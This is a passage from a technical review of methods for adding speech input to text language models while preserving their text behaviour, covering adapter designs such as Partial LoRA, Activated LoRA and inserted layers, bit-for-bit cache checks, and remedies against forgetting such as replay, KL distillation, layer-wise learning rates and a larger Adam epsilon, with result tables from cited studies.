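Chance may explain some of this. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the largest gap is 66 refusals against 52, about one and a half standard errors. But Phi-4-Multimodal also gave more harmful answers in all eight languages. The cause could be a different system prompt, a different version of the backbone or a LoRA left on by mistake, and Microsoft offers no explanation. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities on identical typed prompts would show whether they perform the same computation.

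Using separate LoRAs for text and images preserves a model's behaviour on text only if no LoRA is active for text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Specialized Synergizers for Interleaved Vision-Language Generalists*, froze a model that reads and writes both text and pictures, then added one LoRA for image positions and another for text positions. The original weights stay intact, but the text LoRA still changes the model's text answers.

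### New layers inside a frozen model

A developer can also insert whole transformer layers between the frozen ones. Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe call this multimodal depth upscaling in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*. They tested it on two small text models, adding 8 layers to the 32 in SmolLM2-360M and 6 to the 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B. Each new layer starts as a copy of the layer before it, but with its output matrices set to zero. A layer adds what these matrices produce to its input, so at first each new layer passes every vector on unchanged.

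They trained the new layers and the embeddings for new speech tokens on about 48,000 hours of English speech with transcripts, and used no text-only data. For comparison, they trained the original layers with full fine-tuning or with a LoRA that had as many trainable weights as the new layers (ranks 144 and 356). The table gives the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly and the average accuracy on eight text tests.

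| Model | Method | Clean speech | Harder speech | Text tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | Original | – | – | 56.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.7 | 6.0 | 34.6 |
| | LoRA | 11.3 | 17.3 | 34.9 |
| | New layers, spread evenly | 3.1 | 6.7 | 54.9 |
| | New layers, upper half only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 55.9 |
| 1.7B | Original | – | – | 69.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.3 | 5.6 | 36.5 |
| | LoRA | 3.2 | 7.1 | 33.4 |
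| | New layers, spread evenly | 2.4 | 5.5 | 60.8 |
| | New layers, upper half only | 2.9 | 6.3 | 66.4 |

Guessing would score about 34% on these text tests, because five offer four options and three offer two. Full fine-tuning and LoRA therefore removed nearly all of the ability these tests measure. Adding new layers preserved most of it, and when those layers were spread evenly, the model transcribed speech almost as well as it did after full fine-tuning. On the larger model, layers designed for speech recognition did slightly better, getting 2.3% and 5.3% of words wrong and scoring 62.3 on the text tests.

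With evenly spread layers, however, the larger model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing, compared with 8% for the smaller one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a much larger backbone may not be as well protected.

The model's output on text changes even though the original weights are frozen, because text also passes through the new layers. Suppose the vector at a text position is (1, 0), and the next frozen layer multiplies it by the row (2, 3), which gives 2. If the new layer first adds (0.1, 0.2), the frozen layer receives (1.1, 0.2) and gives 2.8. Training on speech does not teach the new layers to add zero at the positions of typed prompts.

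Placing the new layers in the upper half leaves the computation in the lower half unchanged, which may be why this placement best preserved the model's behaviour on text. In the layers designed for speech recognition, text skips the convolutional part but still goes through the attention and feed-forward parts. If text positions skipped the new layers entirely, the model would process typed prompts exactly as the original does, as with Partial LoRA, but Yano and colleagues did not test this.

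Removing the new layers restores the original model exactly, as long as the software also blocks any speech tokens added to the output vocabulary. Switching off an ordinary LoRA would do the same, so both designs can offer the same guarantee for users who either type or speak. The new layers have the advantage when a prompt mixes speech and text and the added weights have to stay on. In individual demonstrations rather than a benchmark, the larger model could translate a spoken sentence into French, put it into simpler English or summarise it when given a few examples and a typed instruction. The fully fine-tuned version only repeated the word "in" each time.

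### Switching the update on after a marker

Activated LoRA divides the prompt by order. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, use a short sequence of tokens to turn the update on. If that sequence starts at position t, a matrix W computes

- y_i = Wx_i for positions before t
- y_i = Wx_i + BAx_i from position t onwards.

Everything before t has exactly the same internal vectors, keys and values as in the original model, as does text before a recording in Partial LoRA. If the prompt doesn't contain the marker, the entire output is identical to the original model's.

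Greenewald and colleagues developed Activated LoRA for text models that switch between tasks, such as writing an answer and then checking it. An ordinary LoRA would have to reprocess the whole conversation, because its keys and values differ from the original model's. Activated LoRA continues from the existing cache, which made the checking step up to 35 times faster. Other adapters and the original model can reuse the same cache. But if the original model continues after an adapter has written a passage, the software has to recompute the cache for that passage.

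Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into vLLM. Their version computes each output with and without the added term, then uses a mask to select the right one at each position, even when requests in a batch switch to the adapter at different points. A similar mask could select speech positions for Partial LoRA. The added term would still be computed at text positions, but the speech positions would not have to be gathered from every prompt.

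For speech, a developer could put the marker after the recording. The original weights would then process the recording and the updated weights would generate the answer, which is the reverse of Partial LoRA. This should suit skills such as phonetic transcription, which in Loos and Eberle's experiments depended mostly on the weights in use during the answer. For a typed follow-up, the software could switch the update off and recompute the cache for the answer to the spoken question. The original weights would then process the whole conversation, although it would still contain the connector's vectors and the words the updated model generated.

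However, the update can't change how the model reads the recording. Greenewald and colleagues found that Activated LoRA sometimes needs a higher rank than ordinary LoRA, and suggested that an ordinary LoRA can store useful information in the prompt's keys and values. They start the update at the marker, before the answer begins, partly so that it applies to more positions.

### Checking for a bit-for-bit match

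Even when a design provably preserves the original computation, its code can still have bugs. *Glance* (Metinov and Arziev, 2026) provides a good example of how to check for them. It uses one model both to find relevant passages and to answer from them. In one version, the original weights process the passages, an activated adapter scores each one with a short probe, and the original weights then continue from the same cache to generate the answer.

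They checked the cache on a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights. Some of its layers store keys and values, while others keep a running state that summarises all earlier text, so they compared both. All 48 stored arrays matched the original model's bit for bit. When they left the adapter on while the model read the passages, the largest difference was 8.18, so the test could detect a failure. The probe outputs still differed from the original model's, so the cache didn't match only because the adapter never switched on.

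The restriction had little effect on ranking quality. On two search tests, the activated adapter scored 0.740 and 0.351, compared with 0.744 and 0.351 for an adapter trained the same way but active at every position. Each version had only one training run.

A developer adding speech could run the same kind of check:

1. Run typed prompts through the original and adapted models, and compare every stored key and value and all the logits. The largest difference should be zero.
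2. Repeat the comparison with the update deliberately left on. The difference should no longer be zero.
3. Run a spoken prompt with and without the update, and confirm that the output changes.
4. Put typed and spoken prompts in the same batch, and check that each typed prompt still matches the original model's output for the same batch layout.

The last step would catch the batching problem in Phi-4-Multimodal's code. If a design is also meant to preserve how the model processes text before a recording, the developer should compare the cache up to the start of the recording too.

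Both models need to run on the same hardware with the same software and number format, so that rounding does not differ. When Metinov and Arziev ran their ranking adapter in vLLM instead of their usual software, its probabilities shifted by 0.006 on average and by up to 0.10, and 4 of 400 decisions changed, although the weights were the same. They ran the bitwise check on a much smaller model than the 9-billion-weight one in their main experiments. A developer should therefore repeat the check on the model and software that users will use.

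## Limiting drift when shared weights are trained

Sometimes a developer has to train weights that also process text, for instance to make a model speak its answers or to teach it a skill it needs when it generates them. The model's behaviour on text can then drift, and the exact guarantees of Partial LoRA and similar designs no longer hold. The developer can reduce the drift by including text in the training data, using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, or limiting which weights change and by how much.

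### Replay

Replay adds a text term to the training loss:

L = L_speech + λ L_text.

The weight λ sets how much a change on text counts. Many developers mix text examples into the batches instead of setting λ explicitly, and the share of text then has the same effect.

Peng and colleagues kept most of their model's ability to handle typed input by training with 15% text-only samples, but a far smaller share can also help. In *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training* (Interspeech 2025), Hsiao, Lu and colleagues compared replay with two other remedies for forgetting. They trained the text part of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct to transcribe speech, then to read text aloud, and finally to answer spoken questions aloud. With replay, each stage also included a sample from every earlier stage and from a collection of written instructions and answers. Each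 sample was 0.5% the size of the new dataset.

The other two remedies need no extra training. Merging averages the final weights with those from earlier stages and from the original model. Scaling multiplies the LoRA term by a smaller constant when the model is in use. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for IFEval, the percentage of prompts whose instructions the model followed in full.

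| Remedy | Llama Questions, typed | Web Questions, typed | Trivia QA, typed | IFEval, typed | Web Questions, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | 61.5 | 78.9 | 67.1 | – |
| None | 14.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Merging (plain average) | 19.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| Scaling | 15.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 24.2 |

Replay preserved the model's answers to spoken questions as well as typed ones, presumably because both rely on facts the model would otherwise forget. Even with replay, the model ended up almost 20 points worse at following instructions.

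The other two remedies had little chance to work in this test. The plain average gave 90% of the weight to the final model and 2% to the original, and scaling reduced the LoRA term by at most 12%. Hsiao and colleagues had also fully trained the embeddings, the output layers and the last five attention layers, which scaling the LoRA term doesn't change. The result therefore strongly supports replay but is only weak evidence against merging.

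Replay can also bring little benefit. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes full fine-tuning of a Qwen2.5 model on text based on clinical guidelines. In one set of runs, this lowered scores on general tests by only 1.9 points. Adding 50% replay of English web text recovered about half a point, but the model learned less of the new material.

### Which text to mix in

The obvious text to include in training is the text that trained the backbone. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Audex, a model that understands and generates speech and other sounds. The team had access to the backbone's training text because the backbone, like Audex, came from NVIDIA. They trained Audex on 157.4 billion audio tokens and 320.5 billion text tokens, so about two thirds of the total was text, and they reused the backbone's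 post-training data.

| Typed test | Backbone | Audex |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.4 | 91.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Finding a passage in 256,000 tokens | 100 | 99.4 |
| Finding a passage in 1 million tokens | 99.0 | 83.4 |

Most of the losses are small. The one large loss is on very long documents, possibly because Kong and colleagues had filtered out text examples longer than 200,000 tokens. Replay alone doesn't explain why the other losses are small, because they finished with text-only reinforcement learning and a further round of distillation. By comparison, Qwen3-Omni scores 73.7 on AIME 2025 against 85.0 for its text-only counterpart.

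Most developers have no access to a backbone's training data, but they can use the backbone to generate text. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining part of the original post-training data with conversations and reasoning that the unmodified model generated.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested self-generated text on its own in *Forgetting in Language Models*. Prompted with only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced texts including a medical abstract, a history of the Cinderella story and a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits, using either this text or public text collected for a different model, OLMo 3, as replay.

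When L_text was the KL divergence from the original model, both kinds of text prevented almost all the forgetting on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. When L_text was ordinary next-token cross-entropy, the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay.

The museum example shows why. The original model gives *no* a probability of 0.8 after the typed question, and the adapted model has drifted to 0.6. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds of *no* is:

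- 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for the KL divergence
- 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for cross-entropy if the replayed text says *no*
- 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for cross-entropy if it says *yes*.

Suppose the original model gives *yes* a probability of 0.2 and the model being trained gives it 0.4. On text sampled from the original model, the cross-entropy correction to the *yes* logit is −0.4 when the answer is *no* and 0.6 when it is *yes*, which averages 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.2. The KL divergence gives the same correction with less noise. If the text comes from someone else and the answer is always *yes*, cross-entropy pushes the model further from its original answer. The KL divergence still gives −0.2, because its target comes from the original model and the text serves only as context.

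Replay also let Marek and colleagues shorten training by using a high learning rate without the forgetting it otherwise caused. Replay failed when the model had no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, however they weighted the replay term.

Nearly all of the models tested were tiny, and none handled speech. The self-generated text also looks like web documents, so it may do little to preserve refusals or conversational habits. A developer who wants to preserve those should probably also train on the original model's answers to chat prompts, including harmful prompts.

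### Splitting the speech gap into two parts

A teacher can supply targets for the speech data as well. The most detailed study of this is *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 and introduced a method called SALAD. It starts from the gap between the original model's score on typed questions and the adapted model's score on the same questions spoken, and traces this gap to two causes. Let Q be the original model and P the adapted one:

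- Forgetting is the KL divergence from Q's next-token distribution to P's when both receive text.
- Misalignment is the KL divergence from P's distribution after text to P's distribution after the same content with some or all of it spoken.

Suppose Q gives *no* 0.8 after the typed museum question, while P gives it 0.6 after the typed question and 0.5 after the spoken one. Forgetting is 0.09 and misalignment only 0.02. Someone who measured misalignment alone would think the model nearly finished, although its spoken answer is 0.19 away from the original typed one. (KL divergences don't add up, so the two parts needn't sum to the whole.)

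The researchers trained many versions of Qwen2.5-3B on sequences that switch between speech and text. Their loss was a mixture,

L = α L_distil + (1 − α) L_likelihood,

where L_distil compares P, given the mixed sequence, with a frozen Q that receives all of it as text. L_likelihood is the usual cross-entropy on the next written token.

With likelihood alone, misalignment grew as training data increased. With any amount of distillation, it fell as data increased, and more distillation lowered it further. Fitted curves for natural speech levelled off at 0.32 for α = 0.25 and at 0.13 for pure distillation. Synthetic speech made from a broad collection of web pages lowered the limit for pure distillation to 0.04, but misalignment still grew under likelihood alone.

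Distillation helped much less on typed questions. Forgetting was worse when training with likelihood alone, but it increased with more data under every objective, and typed scores hardly depended on α. This makes sense because L_distil never compares the two models on a prompt that is entirely text.

### Choosing what to turn into speech

Recorded speech covers fewer subjects than written text, so distillation on recordings leaves the model weak on topics such as molecular biology. SALAD fills these gaps with a small amount of synthetic speech:

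1. Train with pure distillation on 141,612 hours of audiobooks and other recordings.
2. Sort a large collection of web text into 128 clusters by topic.
3. Turn a few samples from each cluster into speech and measure how far the adapted model is from the teacher on them.
4. Draw new text from each cluster with a probability proportional to the cluster's size times the fifth power of that distance, turn it into speech and continue training.

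Because the distance is raised to the fifth power, a cluster on which the model is twice as far from the teacher is 32 times as likely to supply a given text. The researchers dropped the 15% of clusters that the speech synthesiser read worst, such as those full of web addresses and citations, because the model could never have matched the teacher on garbled audio.

The researchers used only 1% as much synthetic speech as natural speech. With this selection, the 3-billion-weight model scored 76.7% on spoken OpenBookQA, compared with 71.9% when they drew the same amount of text at random. The gain was three points on MMSU and one or less on the other four tests. Favouring the gaps too strongly, with powers above five, did worse than random choice except with very small budgets.

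The table gives average accuracy over six multiple-choice tests. Each gap is the original text model's score on typed input minus the score in the column before it, so a negative gap is an improvement.

| Model | Spoken | Gap | Typed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD, 3B | 72.0 | 4.6 | 76.9 | −0.5 |
| Whisper, then Qwen2.5-3B | 73.8 | 2.5 | – | – |
| SALAD, 7B | 75.4 | 6.2 | 82.2 | −0.9 |
| Whisper, then Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 2.2 | – | – |
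| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 5.0 | 78.4 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4 | 20.1 | 69.9 | 13.6 |

SALAD comes close to Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken questions with less than a tenth of the speech data, and it loses nothing on typed questions. However, the simple pipeline, which leaves the text model untouched, does better at both model sizes. The larger SALAD model has the wider gap on spoken questions. Its learning rate was a tenth of the smaller model's, so it may have adapted less.

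The SALAD paper credits distillation for the intact scores on typed input, but text replay is another likely reason, since the appendix reports that a third of the batches in both training stages were plain text. The main results don't include a model trained without this replay. All six tests are multiple choice, and the backbones had no chat training, so they had no refusal behaviour and little instruction following to lose.

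### A frozen teacher and text batches together

*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (October 2026) includes some of the missing comparisons. Its model continues spoken input aloud, writing each word as text just before speaking it. A frozen copy of the backbone, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the transcript and supplies the target for each written word. When replay is used, one batch in five is plain web text, trained with the usual next-token loss.

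One measure of quality is the perplexity of the continuations under another language model, where lower is better:

| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 58.9 |
| Distillation | 56.9 |
| Distillation and replay | 51.0 |

Replay appears to matter more here, but the table has no row for replay alone, so the six points could depend on having both. The replay version also trained for 50,000 steps rather than 40,000, but a fifth of its batches were text, so it had about as many speech steps as the others.

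The study does test replay alone for factual recall. Replay increased the share of facts the model could complete, and adding distillation increased it further, generally by more when the distillation loss had a higher weight. Distillation also helped with typed prompts, although its loss applied only after speech. So distillation from a frozen teacher can partly protect behaviour on typed prompts even when its loss doesn't cover them, at least when combined with replay. The study doesn't report factual recall for distillation without replay.

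When the prompt was spoken, neither remedy came close to preserving the backbone's knowledge. Within five attempts, the backbone completed 77.9% of the facts in text, while the adapted model completed 22.4% in speech. With a 1.7-billion-weight backbone, the figures were 86.6% and 37.9%. Some of the gap comes from the model mishearing the prompt or mispronouncing the answer.

### Limiting which weights move

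A developer who has neither text to replay nor memory for a teacher model can restrict the update itself. *Understanding Textual Capability Degradation in Speech LLMs via Parameter Importance Analysis* (September 2025) estimates how much each weight matters for text by taking the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. This approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The estimate works well. In a model with 8 billion weights, setting the top 3% to zero raised perplexity on text from 3.12 to about 260,000, while setting the bottom 3% to zero raised it to only 3.19.

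The researchers then add up the importance I of the weights in each layer and multiply that layer's learning rate by

1 − 0.4 × (I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min).

The least important layer trains at the full rate and the most important one at 60% of it. They compared this with full fine-tuning and with a rank-16 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Web Questions, typed | Web Questions, spoken | Llama Questions, typed | Llama Questions, spoken |
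|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | – | 84.7 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.7 | 38.7 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Layer-wise rates | 57.6 | 39.6 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| LoRA | 56.7 | 42.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

Both remedies beat full fine-tuning on every test. The evidence for a trade-off between them, with one better at preserving text ability and the other at answering spoken questions, comes mostly from the spoken scores. LoRA leads by 3.3 points on spoken Web Questions, while the typed scores differ by 0.9 points on one test and by one question out of 300 on the other. Raising the LoRA rank to 24 lowered the Web Questions scores to 54.7 typed and 40.1 spoken.

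They attribute the damage to a shift in which layers matter for text, but their results don't fit this explanation very well. The shift was much more severe in a 1-billion-weight model, yet full fine-tuning lowered that model's scores on typed questions less (by 2.4 and 0.7 points) than the larger model's (by 3.0 and 4.7).

It may matter more which part of each layer moves. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, taught models that accept images five skills in turn, such as counting objects and reading clocks, and tracked eight other tests:

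| Weights trained | Gain on new skills | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention matrices only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Feed-forward part, except its last matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Their explanation is that the last feed-forward matrix writes directly into the vectors from which the model predicts its next word. After training on counting, models whose whole feed-forward part was trainable were more likely to put numbers into ordinary picture captions. Some of the lost ability came back when the model learned the next skill, which suggests that it had picked up a habit of answering in a certain form rather than lost the knowledge. All eight of the other tests involve images, so the results don't show what happened to text-only prompts. The recipe would also need care with speech, because Loos and Eberle's cached habits had their effect in the attention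 matrices.

Two more text-only comparisons confirm that LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a small model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, LoRA lowered scores on general tests by 6.0 points, while full fine-tuning lowered them by 1.9.

### Words that the new data never uses

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) identifies a more specific source of forgetting in the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. At every position in training, the row for the correct token moves towards the current internal vector, and every other row moves away from it in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that row's token. The row for a token that never occurs in the new data therefore only moves away from these vectors.

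For a rare word these pushes are tiny, but Adam can enlarge them to nearly full-sized steps, as it does with rounding errors. Adam divides by the recent gradient size plus a small constant ε, normally 0.00000001, which limits the enlargement. If a gradient stays at 0.0000001, the step is 91% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 for the output matrix alone cuts the step there to 0.1%.

Han and colleagues tested this on text models with up to 12 billion weights, mostly by training them further on Korean and measuring the loss on English and code. The larger ε removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups (the eighth was unstable at its usual learning rate), mostly without hurting performance on Korean. On a Qwen model, 1% replay alone removed 28% of the forgetting, the larger ε alone removed 70%, and using both removed 80%.

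The benefit depends on the vocabulary of the new data. The larger ε removed only 6% to 15% when the new data was English instructions, which use most of the tokens that the English tests need.

These experiments used only text corpora, so it is unclear how much the effect matters for speech. It plausibly does matter, because audiobook transcripts contain hardly any program code or mathematical notation, and a model learning to output speech tokens trains on many positions where no text token is correct. Hsiao and colleagues trained their output layers in full and saw the worst forgetting when the model learned to read aloud, which would be consistent with the effect mattering for speech.

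Most LoRA set-ups already leave the output matrix out of training, which is the safest course unless the model needs new output tokens. When Han and colleagues included the output matrix in a LoRA run, forgetting rose 23-fold. Even with the matrix frozen, the probabilities of rare words can change because training changes the vectors that the matrix multiplies.

### What each method needs and where it fails

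The methods differ in what a developer must have at hand and in which inputs they never check.

| Method | Original data | Second model | Main settings | Inputs left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with next-token loss | Yes, or text from a similar model | No | Share of text | Kinds of prompt missing from the mixture |
| Replay with KL divergence | No | Yes, or its saved probabilities | λ, choice of text | The same |
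| Frozen teacher on speech | No, but needs transcripts | Yes | Weight of the teacher's loss | Typed prompts; sounds with no transcript |
| Layer-wise learning rates | Some text to measure importance | No | Range of rates | Any, since no loss covers text |
| LoRA or selected matrices | No | No | Rank, learning rate, choice of matrices | Any, for the same reason |
| Larger ε for the output matrix | No | No | ε | Any affected by changes in other weights |

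With LoRA, the second model takes no extra memory because the original weights are still in memory. With full fine-tuning, the developer can save the second model's probabilities for a fixed set of texts, but a full distribution over 150,000 tokens at every position takes a lot of space.

Replay and KL penalties limit drift only on the kinds of input their examples cover, and prompts that mix speech with text are easy to overlook, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

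A text teacher also cannot teach a model about music or background noise, which matters when the starting model can already process audio. *X-OPD* reports that such a model's accuracy on MMAR, a test of reasoning about speech, music and other sounds, fell from 71.3% to about 60% after ordinary fine-tuning, and just as far after distillation on fixed answers. When the model instead wrote its own answers during training and the teacher scored them, accuracy stayed between 69.3% and 70.7%. The model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so correcting them probably changes the weights less than training it to imitate answers from another source.
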